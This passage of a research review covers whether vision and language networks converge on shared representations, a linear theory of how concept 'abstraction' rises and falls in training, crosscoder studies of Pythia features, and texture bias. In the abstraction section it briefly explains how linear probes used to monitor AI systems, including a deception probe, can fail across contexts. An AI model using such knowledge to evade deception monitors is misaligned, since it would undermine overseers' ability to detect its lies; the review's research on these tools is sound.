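| One of each | 0.31 | 0.49 |

Untrained networks scored close to zero on individual items, so this measure passes the test that CKA failed. Training on captions doesn't explain the result either, because a DINO network trained only on images agreed with the language model Llama almost as well as CLIP, which learns from captions, did (0.306 against 0.311).

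Shang and colleagues conclude that models do converge on a shared reality. The category scores make this fairly plausible for two language models. For vision and language, the cosines of 0.49 and 0.31 correspond to angles of about 61 and 72 degrees, while unrelated directions would be roughly 90 degrees apart. The agreement is real, but a direction taken from one model and used in the other would be badly off.

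The method may also favour broad differences. Averaging all the photographs of dogs removes the differences between individual dogs, and agreement was higher after averaging. Two photographs picked at random usually show different kinds of things, so the step between them mostly reflects a difference of category. Shang and colleagues suggest testing pairs from within one category, and acknowledge that they didn't check whether the agreement they found persists where the nearest-neighbour score collapses. They also didn't test the largest current models.

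### Moving "elephant" into another model

All of these studies measure the similarity between networks without intervening in them. A stronger test is to move something from one network into another and see whether it works there. Murphy and Brostow (2026) tried this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* with J-spaces, the sets of directions that most raise a model's tendency to produce each word or class.

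They subtracted the direction for "dog" from the direction for "elephant" in Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained only on text. They then used a rotation fitted on 1,446 other words to translate the result into a direction in Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. They gave Qwen3-VL an image made of two photographs of dogs side by side and added the translated direction only to the part of the network's data that came from the left half. Its answer about the left half changed to "elephant", while its answer about the right half was still "dog".

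Across 24 such swaps with directions from four language models, Qwen3-VL named the new object in the altered half 92% of the time. The rate was 100% with its own direction for the word and 90% with a real photograph of the new object. A rotation fitted on mismatched words never worked. The change also depended partly on what was in the picture, since the same direction worked much less often on unrelated or blank images, so it wasn't simply forcing the word into the answer.

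This is the most striking evidence for a shared representation, because the translated direction changes the second model's description of an image. But Qwen3-VL's developers trained it on pictures paired with text, so they had already connected the two. Some of the effect also comes from which words tend to occur together. On whole images, the translated directions succeeded 87% of the time, while GloVe, an older set of word representations based on counts of words occurring together, succeeded 51% of the time.

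Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with 19 image classifiers trained without text, using only a number to label each category. Adding a language model's translated direction for a category multiplied the odds of that category about twentyfold, and directions moved from the classifiers to the language models also worked. But the twentyfold increase was only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction, measured on a logarithmic scale. About two thirds of the increase also went to closely related categories. The right category rose more than all its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance, so even here the networks' representations matched better for the general kind of thing than for the exact category.

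The classifiers had also learned categories that people chose. DINO networks, which learn without labels, matched the language models in J-space no better than networks with random layers did, although DINO's ordinary representations showed some agreement. This suggests that vision and language networks act on their representations in similar ways mainly when people train both to use human categories. Murphy and Brostow think an output with meaning, such as words or named classes, may be necessary for this similarity.

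Their work also shows why untrained controls are needed. The J-spaces of language models from different families had an average CKA of 0.78, compared with 0.002 when the researchers shuffled the words. But when they replaced the inner layers with random ones and kept the trained weights that produce the words, the CKA was still 0.57. The inner layers' training accounts for the remaining 0.21.

### How far the agreement goes

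Missing detail in the captions might explain why vision and language networks disagree about close matches. To test this, Koepke and colleagues had a Gemini model write captions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, the collection used to train AlexNet. Agreement rose with longer captions but levelled off somewhere between 100 and 250 words, and it remained below the level of agreement between two vision networks.

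The size of the gap depended on the measure. On CKA, which mostly reflects the largest differences between items, agreement between vision and language networks was 83% to 92% of that between two vision networks. On a measure that compares how the networks rank all the distances between items, it was only 51% to 58%. When Koepke and colleagues kept just the three main directions of variation in each network, agreement on the second measure was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they restored the rest. Each network used the discarded detail consistently, so it wasn't noise, but the networks arranged it differently.

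One result only partly fits their conclusion that the networks share coarse structure but differ in fine structure. Within a single ImageNet category, agreement between vision and language networks on the order of distances was 77% to 85% of the agreement between vision networks. For distances between category averages, it was about 84% of the agreement between the two vision networks that agreed least. So with detailed captions, vision and language networks agree to some extent about which dogs are more alike, even if they rarely have the same nearest neighbour among millions of pictures.

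It is well established that vision and language networks agree about broad categories. This agreement appears in every one of these comparisons, survives corrections for chance, and is absent in untrained networks, at least for directions. It supports Sutskever's view that a good deal of visual information reaches a network through text. Agreement about finer detail is partial at best. The evidence doesn't show that the networks are approaching one common representation, and the fact that agreement levels off with newer language models counts against it. Developers who want a system to tell similar-looking things apart therefore still have good reason to train it on pictures.

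Even complete agreement wouldn't show that the networks had found the structure of reality. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, so networks could agree because both learned what people notice and name. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but finds the Platonic interpretation unmotivated, because the reality behind the data isn't itself a representation and so representations can't converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the alignment may come from spurious correlations, and suggests judging representations by how systems use them in tasks. Murphy and Brostow's swaps partly do this.

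Nearly all of this evidence concerns how networks represent things, whereas a world model must also predict how things change. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports some convergence among networks that predict what happens next in a visual scene, but finds that the convergence depends on the networks' architecture.

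## How concepts become abstract during training, in theory

Comparing trained networks can show that they share broad categories, but not how they acquire them. In *How are linear representations learned?* (2026), Yang, Saxe and Latham follow a concept through training in a network simple enough to solve exactly. They use *abstraction* to mean the degree to which a concept keeps the same direction in the network's representation when something else about the input changes.

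### Red shapes and blue shapes

Suppose a network sees squares and circles, some red and some blue. Take the average of its representations of the red squares and subtract the average for the red circles. The result, u(red), is the direction from circle to square among red shapes. The blue shapes give u(blue) in the same way. The *abstraction score* is the cosine of the angle between the two:

α = u(red) · u(blue) / (|u(red)| × |u(blue)|)

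A score of 1 means the directions are parallel, and 0 means they are at right angles. A score of −1 means they are opposite, so the step that makes a red shape squarer makes a blue one rounder. Neuroscientists use the same measure on brain recordings and call it parallelism.

The researcher chooses one change to the data, here colour, and the score measures whether a direction survives it, which is part of Constantin's test for a concept. A concept that survives a change of colour might still fail on line drawings.

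Abstraction matters in practice because many methods for monitoring and steering AI systems look for a concept's direction in some examples and then rely on it in others. Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe to tell squares from circles using only red shapes, then tries it on blue ones. Yang and colleagues show that its error rate will be about

Φ(−d × α), where d = |u(blue)| / 2σ

Φ(x) is the chance that a number drawn from a standard bell curve falls below x, and σ is how much individual blue shapes of one kind vary along the probe's direction. The separation term d is therefore large when blue squares and blue circles form tight clusters that are far apart. If α is 0, the probe's accuracy is at chance, and if α is negative, it is below chance.

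The formula assumes that the probe's readings follow a bell curve. It also assumes that the probe's cut-off has been moved to the midpoint between blue squares and blue circles, so it covers only errors of direction. A deception probe trained on staged lies could have the right direction and still fail on real lies because its cut-off was wrong.

### A network simple enough to solve

The network in the theory is linear, so it never sets negative sums to zero. It learns about two concepts with two values each. Let s be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. The average representation of each of the four kinds of shape can then be written as

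r(s, c) = M + s·S + c·C + s·c·X

M is common to all four kinds, S depends only on shape, C depends only on colour, and X depends on the combination of the two. Going from circle to square adds 2S + 2X among red shapes but 2S − 2X among blue ones. S is the signal, because it is the same in both colours. X, the interaction, acts as noise by tilting the two directions apart. If S and X are at right angles, the score depends only on their relative size:

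α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = |X|² / |S|²

If X is half as long as S, for example, the noise-to-signal ratio ν is 0.25 and α is 0.6.

The inputs have their own ratio, νx, and the targets, which are the answers the model is trained to give, have a ratio νy. If the model is trained to give shape and colour separately, νy is 0. It is higher if the model is also trained to give something that depends on the combination, such as whether a shape is either a red square or a blue circle. Yang and colleagues note that νy can also be substantial when a model learns to predict the next word, because each target is a single word drawn from many that could have come next.

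Their main result gives the score that the network approaches if training continues indefinitely:

α = (1 − √(νx·νy)) / (1 + √(νx·νy))

| Targets | νx | νy | √(νx·νy) | Final α | Probe error if d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly mix shape and colour | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.33 | about 25% |
| Keep shape and colour separate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | about 2% |

In both rows νx is 1, so the direction for shape in the raw inputs has an abstraction score of 0. The network in the lower row still ends with a perfectly abstract concept, because shape is independent of colour in the targets. Noise-free inputs would also produce a perfectly abstract concept, even if the targets were noisy.

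Earlier theories predicted perfect abstraction at the end of training. The new law makes the same prediction when the targets are noise-free, and explains why a network might otherwise not reach perfect abstraction. It also suggests that a network's concepts depend heavily on what people train it to predict. Murphy and Brostow's J-space results also suggested that training on human categories is important, although they measured agreement between networks, not abstraction.

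The law assumes that there are only two concepts, each with two values, and that the training data contain equally many examples of all four combinations. It also assumes that M, S, C and X are at right angles to one another in both the inputs and the targets. Real data seldom meet these conditions. The balanced design rules out shortcuts such as detecting grass instead of dogs, so the theory can't predict when a network will learn one.

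### Why abstraction can rise and then fall

The score can go well above its final value during training, because the signal and the interaction grow at different speeds. Let a be the squared size of either part in the network's representation, and let b be the product of that part's strength in the inputs and in the targets. In suitable units, a grows at the rate

da/dt = 2ba / (1 + a)²

While a is small, it grows exponentially, roughly in proportion to e^(2bt). If the signal has the larger b, it becomes much larger than the interaction, and α approaches 1. Once a part is large, the network already predicts most of what that part can explain, so little error remains to drive further growth. From then on, a grows only like 2√(bt). The interaction then catches up until the ratio between the two settles at √(νx·νy), which explains the square root in the final law.

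Take the example with νx = 1 and νy = 0.25, and let both parts start at the same size, so that α begins at 0. Solving the equations for three starting sizes gives these scores:

| Starting size of each part | Highest α | Final α |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 0.0001 | 0.996 | 0.33 |

Smaller starting weights therefore give a higher peak but don't change the final score. The fall is much slower than the rise. With a starting size of 0.01 and b = 1 for the signal, α peaks at about time 4 and is still 0.39 at time 124. Yang and colleagues prove that the time spent near perfect abstraction grows without limit as the starting weights shrink. So a network could look perfectly abstract throughout any training run a developer can afford, even if its final score would be low.

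The theory is least reliable early in training, when the peak occurs. It assumes that the output layer is always optimal for the current representation, as if it learned instantly. When Yang's team simulated ordinary training, with both layers learning at the same speed, α at first followed a different course from the simplified version and came close to it only later.

Experiments with more realistic networks give some support to the rise and fall. The team trained a small convolutional network on computer-generated pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres, in which the floor, walls, size and viewing angle also varied. The network's score didn't rise steadily, and it levelled off well below 1. In another experiment, with small residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input, larger starting weights led to a lower peak, as the theory predicts, although many of its assumptions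 didn't hold for these networks.

### Animals before birds

Andrew Saxe, who co-wrote the theory of abstraction, had earlier co-written another theory that treats learning as a race between patterns of different strength. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018; journal version 2019), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli asked why children generally learn broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants, before finer ones, such as birds versus fish.

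Their network receives the name of an item and learns to predict its properties. Take a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Both animals can move, both plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this table into independent patterns and gives each a strength s. The time needed to learn a pattern is about

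t = (τ / s) × ln(s / ε)

where τ sets the speed of learning and ε is the small size at which every pattern starts. Stronger patterns take less time. In this example the distinction between animals and plants is √3, or about 1.7, times as strong as the one between canary and salmon, so the network learns it in roughly 60% of the time. Broad distinctions are stronger because more items and properties vary together along them.

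For a while during training, the network classes the canary and the salmon as animals but can't tell them apart, so it gives both the average properties of animals, such as a score of about 0.5 for flying. The salmon's score has risen from near 0, and it falls back to 0 once the network learns to distinguish the two. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children who believe that worms have bones, though nobody taught them this. The network makes such mistakes because the quickest way to improve its predictions overall can temporarily make a few of them worse.

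These stages require a hidden layer. A linear network with a single layer of weights can compute everything the deeper one can, but it learns all the patterns at about the same time and never goes through a stage of predicting that salmon can fly. In the deeper network, each layer's weights change at a rate that depends on how large the other layer's weights are, so once the network has learned more of one pattern than of the others, it also learns that pattern faster.

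In the theory of abstraction, the shape signal resembles a broad category. It grows first because it holds across both colours. The interaction, which represents how each colour departs from the general rule, grows later. In both theories, a network learns general rules before exceptions when the general rules are the stronger patterns. But Saxe and colleagues also describe data in which the finer categories differ so sharply that the network learns them first.

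Their theory also describes when two networks will represent the same things alike. If two networks learn the same items and properties, and both find the solution with the smallest weights, the similarities between items will be identical in both. Networks are more likely to find that solution if their weights start small. Networks that start with large weights can give the same answers but differ in which items they represent as similar. Photographs and text are different data, so this doesn't establish the Platonic representation hypothesis. But if broad distinctions are the strongest patterns in both, that could help explain why vision and language networks agree best about broad categories.

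### Depth and nonlinearity

Adding layers brings a linear network's final representation closer to the structure of its targets. If there are L hidden layers and all of them amplify each part equally, the final noise-to-signal ratio in the last hidden layer is

ν = νx^(1/(L+1)) × νy^(L/(L+1))

With νx = 1 and νy = 0.25, one hidden layer gives the α of 0.33 found above, three give 0.48 and nine give 0.55. More layers bring the score closer to 0.6, the abstraction of the targets, but never above it. The score also rises from layer to layer within a single network. In the three-layer network, the final scores are 0.17, 0.33 and 0.48. Depth raises the score only because the targets here are more abstract than the inputs. If they were less abstract, extra layers would lower it.

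Yang and colleagues also checked this on the coloured shapes, using residual networks of two to eight blocks. Deeper networks finished with higher scores, and in the eight-block network the score rose towards the later blocks.

Most practical networks aren't linear. AlexNet sets negative sums to zero, an operation called ReLU, and other networks use smoother curves. The researchers extended their theory to a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer and compared its numbers immediately before and after such an operation. They proved that applying ReLU or an S-shaped curve called erf cannot increase a positive abstraction score and usually reduces it.

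The choice of curve also affects what the network learns. An erf network can end up very close to the linear law, whereas a ReLU network depends more on its inputs and less on its targets. If the targets keep shape and colour completely separate, a linear network reaches an α of 1 whatever its inputs. Under some further assumptions, including that shape and colour are equally strong, a ReLU network does so only if νx is at most 1. At νx = 3, solving the ReLU equations gives a final α of only about 0.12, and as νx grows, α approaches −1.

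In a ReLU network, then, clean labels can't always make up for inputs in which the concept looks very different across contexts. Yang's team suggests that this dependence on input structure might make ReLU-like operations useful for predicting text, where nobody can design clean targets but the inputs have plenty of structure. They haven't tested this, and nobody has solved the theory for networks that are both deep and nonlinear.

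### DINOv3, Gemma 4 and macaques

If nonlinear operations weaken abstraction, removing one from a trained network should strengthen it. Yang and colleagues tested this on DINOv3, a vision network with 24 blocks of layers, using 4,000 pictures of the coloured shapes. They replaced GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, in one block at a time with an operation that leaves its input unchanged, and didn't retrain the network. The abstraction score for shape rose or stayed the same in every block. In the unaltered network, the score rose from earlier to later blocks, as the theory of depth predicts.

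They made a similar change to Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model from Google, by removing the nonlinearity in its last block. The concepts were 18 translation directions, such as English to Spanish, each with 80 word pairs, such as "man" and "hombre". A concept's score was the average cosine between the steps from each word to its translation. The change raised the score for all 18 concepts, and the average rose from 0.207 to 0.242. The researchers also trained probes on half the word pairs to tell the two languages apart and tested them on the other half. Accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.3% on average and fell for only one concept, French to Spanish, from 85.0% to 83.8%.

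Probes could be this accurate despite such a low abstraction score because the score compares individual word pairs, each with its own peculiarities, and because accuracy also depends on how well separated the languages are. The gain is consistent but small. It supports the claim about nonlinear operations, but it doesn't test the rise and fall during training, since both models were already fully trained.

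The evidence from brains compares areas at different depths in the visual system. Yang's team reanalysed public recordings from two macaques in V4, an intermediate area of the visual cortex, and in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which comes later. They used responses to pictures of boats, tables, fruits and animals to study two concepts, whether a thing is natural and whether it has limbs (table legs counted). They used 88 recording sites from each area so that IT wouldn't benefit from having more.

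| Concept | How much higher α was in IT | Probe accuracy in V4 | Probe accuracy in IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has limbs | 0.676 | 37.1% | 59.9% |
| Natural | 0.682 | 38.9% | 65.5% |

Here the researchers trained each probe in one context and tested it in the other. For example, a probe might learn to tell tables from boats and then have to tell animals from fruits. The V4 probes did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, as the error formula predicts when α is negative.

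The difference between the areas is large, but it was measured with four categories of eight objects each, and one monkey supplied only 18 of the 88 V4 sites. It also isn't strong evidence for this theory, because many accounts of vision predict that later areas respond more to what a thing is and less to how it looks, and nobody has established that the brain learns by anything like gradient descent.

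### Parallel directions don't show causes

A network can learn an abstract concept without learning what causes what. Suppose it learns from the hospital's records, and the direction from untreated to treated patients is exactly the same for severe and mild cases. Then α is 1, and a probe trained on severe cases can also identify which mild cases were treated, but this doesn't help anyone decide whom to treat.

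The hospital's table fitted two causal stories, one in which treating everyone would help and another in which the hospital should stop using the treatment. Both stories produce the same records, so a network trained on those records would learn the same weights and have the same α whichever story was true. No measure of how the network arranges the data can therefore show which story is true.

Calling the interaction "noise" could also mislead decision-makers, because it is noise only if the aim is to find one direction that works in every context. If a drug helps one group of patients and harms another, a doctor needs to know about the interaction between drug and group. Losing that information would make a representation more abstract but less useful.

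Saxe and colleagues list "the deduction of causal structure" among the abilities that their linear model can't capture. Abstraction could provide the variables that Pearl's method takes as given, since a direction that keeps its meaning across contexts is a reasonable candidate for such a variable. To find out whether a network also represents the causal links between these variables, researchers have to test its predictions about the effects of interventions.

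## How abstraction changes during training in real networks

"The network's concepts become more abstract" can describe three different changes. As a trained model reads a sentence, its representation of that sentence changes from one layer to the next within a fraction of a second. The representation in any one layer also changes over weeks or months of training. Finally, a large model may represent the same sentence differently from a small one. Evidence about one of these changes is only weak evidence about the others. For example, a concept that appears only in the middle layers may have been there since the first day of training.

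### Following a feature through training

Some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a network saved at intervals during training. The research group EleutherAI published 154 for each model in its Pythia family, from the random weights at step 0 to the finished model at step 143,000. Researchers use checkpoints to track *features* during training. Features are directions in a representation that are active on only a few inputs and often have a recognisable meaning, such as "plural noun".

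The hard part is knowing that a feature in one checkpoint is the same as a feature in the next. Researchers could extract a list of features from each checkpoint and match the lists afterwards, but *Learning to Read Out* (2026) warns that this is error-prone, because even two extractions that differ only in their random starting point find partly different features. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, avoided the problem by analysing 32 checkpoints together with a tool called a *crosscoder*. For each token x, it produces a single list of feature strengths fᵢ(x) and has to rebuild the representation at every checkpoint t from that list:

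representation(x, t) ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) × dᵢ(t) + b(t)

Here dᵢ(t) is the direction of feature i at checkpoint t, and b(t) is a constant. Training penalises the crosscoder for using features, so if a checkpoint lacks a feature, the length of dᵢ(t) shrinks almost to zero. If the direction for plural nouns had a length of 0.05 at step 500 and 0.9 at step 5,000, the model would have formed the feature in between. To check this, Ge's team trained linear probes to detect the features at each checkpoint. The longer a feature's direction was, the fewer errors the probe made, with an average correlation of −0.87.

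In the Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights, some features were present in the randomly initialised network and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, and most of these lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints. Feature directions turned so sharply around step 1,000 that the old and new ones were almost at right angles. A probe trained on a checkpoint from before this turn would therefore probably fail on one from after it.

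Before step 1,000, the models were mostly learning how often each token and each pair of tokens occurs. Ge and colleagues call this the statistical learning phase, and they call the next phase feature learning. Features that respond to the previous token came first, at about steps 1,000 to 5,000. *Induction* features mostly came between steps 10,000 and 100,000. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared in a text, an induction feature becomes active at the next "Harry" and helps the model predict "Potter". Later features tended to be more complex, but only weakly, with a correlation of 0.31 between when 100 features peaked and how complex Claude Sonnet 4 rated them.

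### From "woman" to plural nouns

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, asked which features a model relies on for one particular skill, making verbs agree with their subjects. They estimated how much removing each feature would hurt the model at three checkpoints, then worked out what share of the total effect fell at each one. These are some of the features they found in Pythia-1B:

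| What the feature detects | After 1 billion tokens | After 4 billion | After 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns made from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Detectors for particular words and word fragments mattered most early in training, and detectors for grammatical categories mattered more later. The model's accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. It then levelled off while the features kept changing, so a test score would not have shown the later part of the shift.

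The two studies agree well on timing. Pythia's step 1,000 comes after about 2 billion tokens, in the middle of that rise in accuracy. But all the Pythia models saw the same data in the same order, so agreement among them isn't independent confirmation. Bayazit and colleagues found a similar shift towards general features in OLMo-1B, a model from another developer, which gives some independent support. They acknowledge that labelling features is partly subjective and that their method uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing a feature, which doesn't guarantee a causal effect.

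In the theory of Saxe and colleagues, networks learn the strongest patterns first, which usually means learning broad distinctions before fine ones. But a very common word can be a stronger pattern than a grammatical category, so a network could learn single words before categories without contradicting the theory. Early training also produces some broad features. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) reports that in Pythia-160M, 43% of the features whose activity was most widely spread at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the least widely spread. Neither crosscoder study measured the abstraction score, so they don't test the theory that it rises and then falls.

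It is also unclear when a model has acquired a concept. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracked 12 tasks in Pythia-410M, and in 11 of them a geometric signal peaked before a probe's performance improved fastest. Probes may therefore date the acquisition of a concept too late. Early signs aren't very reliable either. In *Feature Lottery?* (2026), the correlation between how cleanly a feature picked out one part of speech at step 1,000 and at step 20,000 was only 0.41.

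### Spreading out and contracting

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, didn't match features at all. They measured the overall shape of the representations at each checkpoint, using the *effective rank*:

R = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the variation that lies along direction i. If four directions each have a quarter of the variation, R is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, R is about 2.6.

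The training penalty fell steadily, but the effective rank fell, rose and fell again. Li and colleagues saw this in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights and in OLMo-2 models, and they name three phases:

- *Warmup* is a short phase in which the representations collapse onto a few directions and the model's output is repetitive.
- In the *entropy-seeking* phase, the effective rank grows two- to threefold, and the model's predictions increasingly match how often short phrases occur in its training data.
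- In the *compression-seeking* phase, the variation becomes concentrated again. Most of the improvement on factual questions comes here, after the match with short phrases has stopped improving.

The three phases also appeared in a much simpler model, but only when some tokens were more common than others and the representation had fewer dimensions than there were tokens. The model separated common tokens first, and rarer ones then had to share the directions already in use.

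The model does not seem to reduce its knowledge to a few abstract concepts in the last phase. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, removing the ten directions with the most variation barely changed Pythia-1B's accuracy on science questions (0.849, against 0.838 before), while keeping only those ten reduced it to 0.225. Much of the information needed to answer the questions was therefore in the many directions with little variation. Li and colleagues also describe their findings as primarily correlational.

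The shape of a model's representations keeps changing after pretraining. In a model based on Llama 3.1, training on example answers and on human preferences raised the representations' effective rank, while reinforcement learning with checkable answers lowered it. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more problems in a mathematics set than before when given 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given 256. This suggests that reinforcement learning made good answers more likely but reduced the variety of approaches the model would try.

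### From the first layer to the last

Studies of layers take a finished model and compare its representations of the same text at different depths. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) does this for five language models, each with 32 layers and roughly 7 billion weights. It measures *intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent ways representations vary locally. A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three dimensions but has an intrinsic dimension of 2, because an ant on its surface can move in only two independent directions.

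The number of neighbours within a distance r grows like r^d, where d is the intrinsic dimension. Going from the k-th nearest neighbour to the 2k-th therefore multiplies the distance by about 2^(1/d). This factor is 1.41 on the sheet of paper, where d = 2, and 1.014 when d = 50. The researchers estimated d from many such ratios, using passages of 20 tokens, and found that it was in the tens at most, although each representation had 4,096 numbers.

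In every model, d rose to a peak across the layers and then fell. The peak usually began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, though in OPT it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. Before or around the start of the peak, probes became less accurate at recovering the length of a sentence or which words it contained. Within the peak, they came close to their best accuracy at detecting swapped words, words that didn't fit, and clauses in an implausible order. The peak was much lower for shuffled text and absent in untrained models, so it depends on both learning and meaningful input.

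After the peak, the layers usually became less abstract in one respect. It was easier again to tell which words the sentence contained, probably because the model has to produce a particular word in the end. Different concepts also form in different layers. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that in Gemma-2-2B, truthfulness was clearest in the middle layers, while toxicity and sentiment became clear later.

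Language models that predicted text better tended to have an earlier peak. The correlation between a model's prediction error and the layer where its peak started was 0.65. But the 15 data points come from only five models, each tested on three collections of text, so OPT, which had an unusually late peak, could account for much of the correlation.

Cheng and colleagues also looked at Pythia checkpoints and found that, during training, intrinsic dimension rose in all layers and the peak became sharper. Cheng and Antonello (2024) found in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* that training squeezes the first phase of processing, in which the model combines words, into fewer layers. The rise in intrinsic dimension is compatible with Li's compression phase because intrinsic dimension describes how representations vary close to one another, while effective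 rank describes how evenly the whole set spreads over straight directions. One can rise while the other falls, so neither is a direct measure of abstraction.

In *MINDCRAFT*, Tian, He and colleagues (2025) trace how concepts "take shape" through the layers of a finished model, not during training, although the title could suggest either. For example, they change "powerful" to "powerless" in a prompt and find the layers at which the two versions diverge. This is weak evidence about abstraction, because the divergence could come from the different words or the different concepts, and the study relies mostly on illustrative examples.

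### Larger models and shared languages

Translation is a convenient test of abstraction because it changes almost every word but keeps most of the meaning. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing how features influence one another as the model produces an answer. Anthropic's summary concludes that Claude sometimes uses a conceptual space shared between languages, and reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model.

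According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, language-specific features were mostly near the input and output, and shared ones were mostly in the middle layers. In questions about the opposite of a word, the researchers could separately replace the operation (antonym with synonym), the word ("small" with "hot") or the language of the answer. Replacing the operation took an intervention of about the same strength in each language. There would be little reason to expect this if each language had its own machinery for opposites.

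Later work gives stronger evidence that models form features shared between languages than that model size affects this. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that models form these features even when no language dominates the training data, so they aren't just a by-product of translating everything into English. Bayazit and colleagues found that sharing increases with training. In BLOOM-1B, the features that mattered most for grammatical agreement overlapped more between languages after 341 billion tokens than after 55 billion, although accuracy was similar. One feature responded to the idea of a boss in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi. But Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of those Hindi did share simply detected punctuation and brackets.

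Comparing a large model with a small one rarely isolates the effect of size, because developers often change the data and training as well. Even when they keep these the same, the results can be irregular. *The Ignition Index* (2026) compared Pythia models using an index based on how probe accuracy changes from layer to layer. In Pythia-410M, the index rose from about 40 to 66 at step 256 of training, but in the larger Pythia-1.4B it stayed near zero for most of training. The tools can also distort a comparison. Ge's crosscoder had room for 98,304 features in the small Pythia model but only 32,768 in the large one, so comparing the number of features it found in each would have been misleading.

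### Elephant skin on a cat

A network can also do well by learning something easier than the concept its developers had in mind. Geirhos and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, showed networks pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, a standard ResNet-50 chose the shape 22% of the time and people chose it 96% of the time. After training on photographs repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture a poor guide, the same architecture chose the shape 81% of the time. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training data.

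Newer models rely on texture much less. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) reported a shape bias of 87% for a network with 22 billion weights, though it had also trained on far more pictures than ResNet-50. *Are Vision Language Models Texture or Shape Biased and Can We Steer Them?* (Gavrikov et al., 2024) tested models that answer questions about pictures, and could move their shape bias between 49% and 72% just by changing the wording of the question. Those models evidently had information about both shape and texture, and the question influenced which they used.

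A network that prefers shape to texture avoids only one shortcut. It could ignore texture completely and still identify dogs partly by the grass they stand on. These results show that models have improved on a known weakness, but not that they have acquired the concept of a cat.

### The same skull from two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) make a more fundamental objection in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They argue that a network can produce perfect output while its representation is badly organised, and that larger scale may not fix this.

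Their main example comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from sets of 15. A small network draws each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position. One line of pictures led to a skull. Kumar's team rearranged the skull network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layout but random starting weights, to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical.

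Because the only input is a position, the researchers could display what each unit computes as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared early and lasted, and different units represented the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the units' pictures were an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appeared only at the output. When the researchers varied one weight at a time, some weights in the bred network changed the size of the mouth or made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the whole picture and nearly always broke the symmetry.

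Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation *fractured*, because it stores one idea in several disconnected pieces, and *entangled*, because things that should be independent change together. Looking at single units could hide a representation that is just as orderly in some other set of directions, so they also tried another set and moved the weights in random directions. They still found disorder. They argue that the representation matters as well as the output, because a network with fractured concepts will learn new things less easily and perform worse where data are sparse.

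The experiment shows convincingly that identical output doesn't guarantee similar internals, but it is much less clear how far this applies to language models. A network that has to draw only one picture can easily store the two halves of a skull separately, whereas a language model has to fit an enormous amount of text into its weights, so it benefits more from reusing what it has learned. The skull also came from many rounds of human selection, so the comparison isn't only between two ways of adjusting weights.

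For language models, Kumar and colleagues cite GPT-3's counting errors. In all three trials, it gave the correct total of 9 for 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but in another three it gave 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They infer that it used different mechanisms to count different things, but a single unreliable mechanism could also fail on the animals, and six trials on a model from 2020 can't show which explanation is right. They acknowledge that larger models make such errors less often, but argue that the fracture between mechanisms may remain even where tests no longer reveal it.

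Testing that claim requires changing something inside the model, because two representations can agree on all the observed data and still respond differently to an intervention (*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, 2025). The evidence so far is mixed. Replacing "France" with "China" inside Claude worked for several questions, as it should if they all rely on one shared concept, but similar swaps often failed. Many of the model's uses of a concept may therefore not go through one shared representation.

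### What would count as a concept

Constantin's distinction between percepts and concepts suggests a demanding test. The same internal feature should respond to the same thing in different forms, such as English and Hindi, or a photograph and a drawing. Researchers should test the feature on forms they didn't use to find it. Changing the feature should also change how the model handles those new forms, since otherwise the model may not be using the feature.

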